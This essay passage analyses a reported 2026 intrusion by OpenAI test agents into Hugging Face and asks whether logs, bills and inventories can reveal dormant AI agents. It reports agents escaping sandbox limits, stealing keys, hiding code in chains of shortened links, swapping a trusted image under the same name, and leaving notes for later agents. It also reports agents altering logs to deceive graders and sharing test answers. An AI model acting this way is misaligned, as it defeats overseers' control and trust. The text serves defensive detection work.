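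Their base outside OpenAI was a code-testing sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal ran without requiring a login. They stored tools, stolen keys and data in public repositories on Hugging Face itself. They also used a storage account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, with a key that was already public. The evidence therefore ended up in many hands:

| Holder | Records or material | Who examined them |
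|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' transcripts, security alerts and the package service's files | OpenAI, its advisers and three outside reviewers |
| Hugging Face | Logs from its dataset-processing machines, API and network | Hugging Face |
| The Modal customer | The agents' own logs in the sandbox | Hugging Face, which retrieved some of them |
| The Organization 1 user | Attack code and stolen keys in a storage account | OpenAI, which preserved the files |
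| VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service | Copies of files from the public repositories | Open to any subscriber |
| A link-shortening site | Almost a million links containing pieces of code | Volunteer researchers, two months later |

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of the agents' actions, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the company's explanation of how it did this in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The main source was the agents' own logs on the sandbox, some of which Hugging Face retrieved while stopping the intrusion. It reconstructed the agents' commands and matched them with its own logs from the dataset processors, the API and the affected pod (a unit of running software in Kubernetes). The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

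The company was lucky to reach the sandbox in time. The sandbox belonged to a stranger, and someone who found the remains of an intrusion a year later could not count on finding logs there.

The logs were also hard to read. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company then used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers instead. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded most of their traffic.

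Cloud logs contributed less to the reconstruction, but they helped in two ways. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual identity-related API calls by roles belonging to the package service, the kind of activity that a cloud audit log records. The investigation that followed led OpenAI to its own agents. At Hugging Face, network flow logs ruled out the bulk copying of an internal database.

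Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent made every destructive cloud API call as a dry run, which simulates a change without making it. A dry run adds nothing to the bill or the inventory, so only a log can reveal it.

Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the intruder by comparing their evidence, because neither company's records were enough alone. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face keys among the files from the Organization 1 account and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys, and it had seen the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

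### What the agents left behind

The models ran on OpenAI's computers and controlled Hugging Face's machines remotely, so they left tools and access at Hugging Face rather than an agent. According to noze, one set of programs ran on eleven machines and restarted itself whenever it was stopped. Hugging Face removed the intruder's foothold and rebuilt the affected machines. If it had missed one, the program there could have waited indefinitely for commands, but it had no model to make decisions. Such a program is a backdoor, and it becomes part of a dormant agent only if something elsewhere can start a model that has the information needed to reach it.

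Some of what the agents left at OpenAI came closer to dormancy. Starting on 9 July, they replaced a trusted software image in the package service's storage with their own, under the same name. The replacement would have run automatically if OpenAI had created or restarted a test machine that used it. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

Later agents did reuse other leftovers. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service. They used these to make themselves administrators again, then took control of a cluster. OpenAI points out that the agents did not need to keep any program running in the meantime, since they could produce fresh credentials at will. The keys and code were inert until OpenAI itself started another test run, which brought in new agents that could use them.

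Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff terminated six pods that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories in the package service. By 23 July, teams had reported that all work with the model family had stopped. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model), which it describes as "low-traffic". Finding it took six more days even though OpenAI owned the model, the computers and the logs, and was searching hard.

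More material remained public. In *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), the AI security company HiddenLayer catalogued 544 objects in two of the public repositories and retrieved 510 of them. Hugging Face had sent the files to VirusTotal for malware scanning, and VirusTotal still had copies when HiddenLayer published. The files included a database password with no expiry date, which HiddenLayer reported to the company that owned it.

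The links lasted even longer. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes almost a million shortened links, each holding a fragment of code and the address of the next link. More than two months after the intrusion, the researchers followed the links and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners and recognised the code, but it did not know about this list of links. By then the list was fairly harmless, because Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July, and revoking a key disables even the copies that nobody has found.

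### What an agent must keep

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since an agent that keeps nothing can't restart. But the July incident shows that what it keeps doesn't have to be a tidy set of files.

OpenAI's agents used the package service as a message board in May and June, leaving notes for one another. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised version offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the vulnerable functions. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents set up a new message board by a different method.

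OpenAI had trained these agents while the first message board existed. It found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication, and thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents. If so, part of what survived the clean-up was a habit stored in the model's weights. A search for suspicious files would not find that habit, and an inventory would list the weights as an ordinary model.

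Different organizations can also hold the parts of an agent. In July the weights were at OpenAI, stolen keys were on public websites and control programs were on Hugging Face's machines. Somebody who found only the keys or only a control program would have had no reason to suspect a dormant agent. The premise still holds in such a case, but a search for a complete footprint in one place would fail.

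### Footprints in other people's accounts

Every stored file is on a computer that somebody owns or rents. If the computer is in a cloud, it is tied to an account, so the second premise is true in a sense. But the account may belong to somebody with no connection to the agent or its target, and the agent may have added nothing there that counts as a new resource.

The clearest example is a disused German wiki for software developers. On 4 September, the site collusion.wiki published an investigation by Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors. Von Arx belongs to the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents using 3,700 different names had posted 18,000 messages on the German wiki in six weeks. They exchanged test answers and ways around the restrictions on their internet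 access. The programmer Simon Willison dates their first posts to 24 May. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers believe the agents on such sites were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, because the former had permission to use the web.

According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the agents also left instructions on the wiki for whoever would arrive next. If every agent had stopped that day, a later one could still have read them. The instructions amount to an agent's memory, but they don't include a model, credentials or a trigger.

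The wiki's host could not have found those pages in a cloud bill or inventory. The pages were on the wiki's existing server, so there was no new server to list. Willison's 68-megabyte database of the researchers' data would cost about a sixth of a cent a month to keep in AWS's standard storage. The useful record was the wiki's own edit history, which anyone could read.

Even a full edit history did not establish who ran the agents. The researchers attribute them to OpenAI because of the agents' names, traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud and visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns. TechSpot notes that nobody has independently confirmed this.

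Symantec's researchers caught an agent using other people's exposed models. If such an agent went dormant on an infected machine, it would need only its code and a trigger, with no model weights or key to a paid model. The owners of the exposed models would see nothing unusual in their logs or bills, because a dormant agent sends no requests. The owner of the infected machine would see a familiar machine in the inventory at its usual price, since cloud disks generally cost the same however full they are.

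The restart would then appear on the bill of a stranger, who might notice the extra usage and close off the model but could not see the infected machine. Two ordinary precautions help. A posture tool that scans disks could find the agent's files on the infected machine, and owners who require a login for their models take away what the agent needs to restart, even if they don't know it exists. Symantec's researchers observed the agent they described at work, and none of this implies that it was ever dormant.

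The second premise also covers only agents in a cloud. One of the systems that copied itself in the Fudan University experiments could run on a personal computer, which would not appear in any cloud provider's billing records or asset inventory.

### Resources and their contents

The third premise is true of things a provider sells or manages separately, such as buckets, functions and roles, but not of what is inside them.

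OpenAI had to clean up the 311 repositories, administrator accounts and load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among machines. The repositories were entries in the package service, so a cloud inventory would list at most the server and storage that the service ran on. The same is probably true of the administrator accounts, if they were accounts in that service. The agents also created the load balancers in OpenAI's public cloud environment, where such resources normally have their own inventory entries, creation events and charges.

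Companies can close much of this gap by reviewing their larger applications the way they would review an AWS account. A package service, a code repository or a database system has its own users, permissions and scheduled jobs, which an administrator can list. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found an unauthorised persistent user in the package service, along with plug-ins that could run commands. The agents had begun installing the plug-ins on 26 June, so a routine review of users and plug-ins could have found both earlier.

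A list of names won't show that a trusted item has been replaced by another with the same name. The substituted image at OpenAI kept the expected name but had different contents. Comparing the hash of a stored image with that of the original reveals such a swap. According to noze, Hugging Face used this method to confirm that its published images and packages were intact.

An agent might try to remove itself from the record. OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, mainly to deceive the automated graders. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Swarm traces reports that agents tried to delete evidence of their attacks, though a great deal of it survived in public. These failures are mildly reassuring about records that an agent can't reach, but they provide little evidence about a log stored in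 an account where the agent has administrator rights.

### Holders who missed what they had

The fourth premise is the weakest. People may not read a record even when they have a reason to, and those who do may not recognize an agent's traces in it.

OpenAI had the records and a strong reason to read them, and its staff did read them. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. After the outage a week later, the incident response leaders still did not understand what the message board meant. The intrusion at Hugging Face reached the company's production systems on 11 July.

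Hugging Face had a similar experience on a shorter timescale. In its first disclosure, the company credited an AI-assisted system with connecting separate warning signs and detecting the attack. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools had produced signals, but nothing had raised their priority enough for anyone to see the whole attack while it was happening. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signs late. The agents in that attack averaged about 160 recovered actions an hour, whereas the agent in the running example runs a small function once a month.

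The wiki is a more telling case for dormant agents, because nobody there was looking for an intruder. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed the activity until late August. But according to TechSpot, a moderator had begun deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, and one agent reacted by creating a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". The moderator apparently took the pages for junk, a sensible reading of thousands of strange edits on a disused wiki.

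The link-shortening site had even less reason to investigate, because it routinely handles large numbers of odd-looking links and the attack harmed somebody else. The researchers found the links partly by luck. In September the founders of Parse, a software start-up, learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. They searched public link-scanning tools for traces, found a chain of about a dozen links, and decoded a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. They and their colleagues then spent two weeks collecting and decoding the rest. Volunteers have continued to find other websites with traces of agents, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

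Outsiders need the holder's permission to check the most informative records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to form their own view of what the agents did. Such access is possible after a famous incident, but nobody is likely to arrange it for an unexplained cloud function that runs once a month.

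The same evidence also supports a more hopeful reading. HiddenLayer calls the July operation "extremely noisy". The agents built the same tool several times, guessed at file names they could have looked up, and ran four overlapping control processes on one machine. If dormant agents are as careless, they will leave many more records than the first premise requires, and a competent administrator should come across some of them.

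The known cases are some evidence, but they are a biased sample because noisy agents are easier to notice. An agent that installed one function and stopped would not be in the sample. The 2026 incidents show that agents can leave conspicuous traces and that people can still overlook those traces for weeks, but they are no basis for estimating how many quieter agents exist.

HiddenLayer also observes that a human team would have spread the July operation over weeks or months, lying dormant between phases because people need time to plan and build tools. The agents did the work in hours and didn't need to pause. If that is typical, many dormant agents will be ones that somebody forgot or that are waiting for an outside event. Forgotten agents are usually in the account of the company that built them, where the records are best.

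### Which dormant agents the records cover

The qualified argument supports different conclusions for different kinds of agent. The table applies to a company that has turned on an asset inventory and a detailed billing export, and still has the relevant log entries.

| Where the dormant agent is | What the log, bill and inventory show | What finding it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| In a company's account, with its own function, schedule, identity and weights | All its parts, the cost of the weights and who installed them | Somebody who asks what the parts are for |
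| The same, but using a hosted model | The function, schedule and identity, with almost no cost | A way to tell it from ordinary scheduled jobs |
| In an account that its operator pays for | The same as above, but the operator holds the records | Action by the provider |
| Inside a machine or application that already existed | Perhaps how the intruder got in, but no new resource or charge | Disk scans and the application's own lists of users and jobs |
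| On a public website, as notes, code or keys | Nothing that a company could recognise in its own account | The site's history, and somebody who knows what to look for |
| In several places, with a part in each | At most one part per holder | Holders who compare their records |
| On a computer outside any cloud | Nothing until it uses a cloud account | Security software on that computer |

The original argument works best for the agents in the first two rows, because their triggers and identities stay in the inventory even if the logs have expired and many harmless resources surround them. A company that inventories every account and region, and requires an explanation for each scheduled function, can find such an agent without already knowing it exists.

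The third row depends on the provider comparing accounts, which it has no established practice of doing for this purpose. In each of the last four rows, at least one premise fails, and better cloud logging would not fix that. The owner of an existing server could find an agent hidden in it, but would need other tools. Anyone could find material on public websites, but in the cases so far it stayed there until a few curious people went looking.
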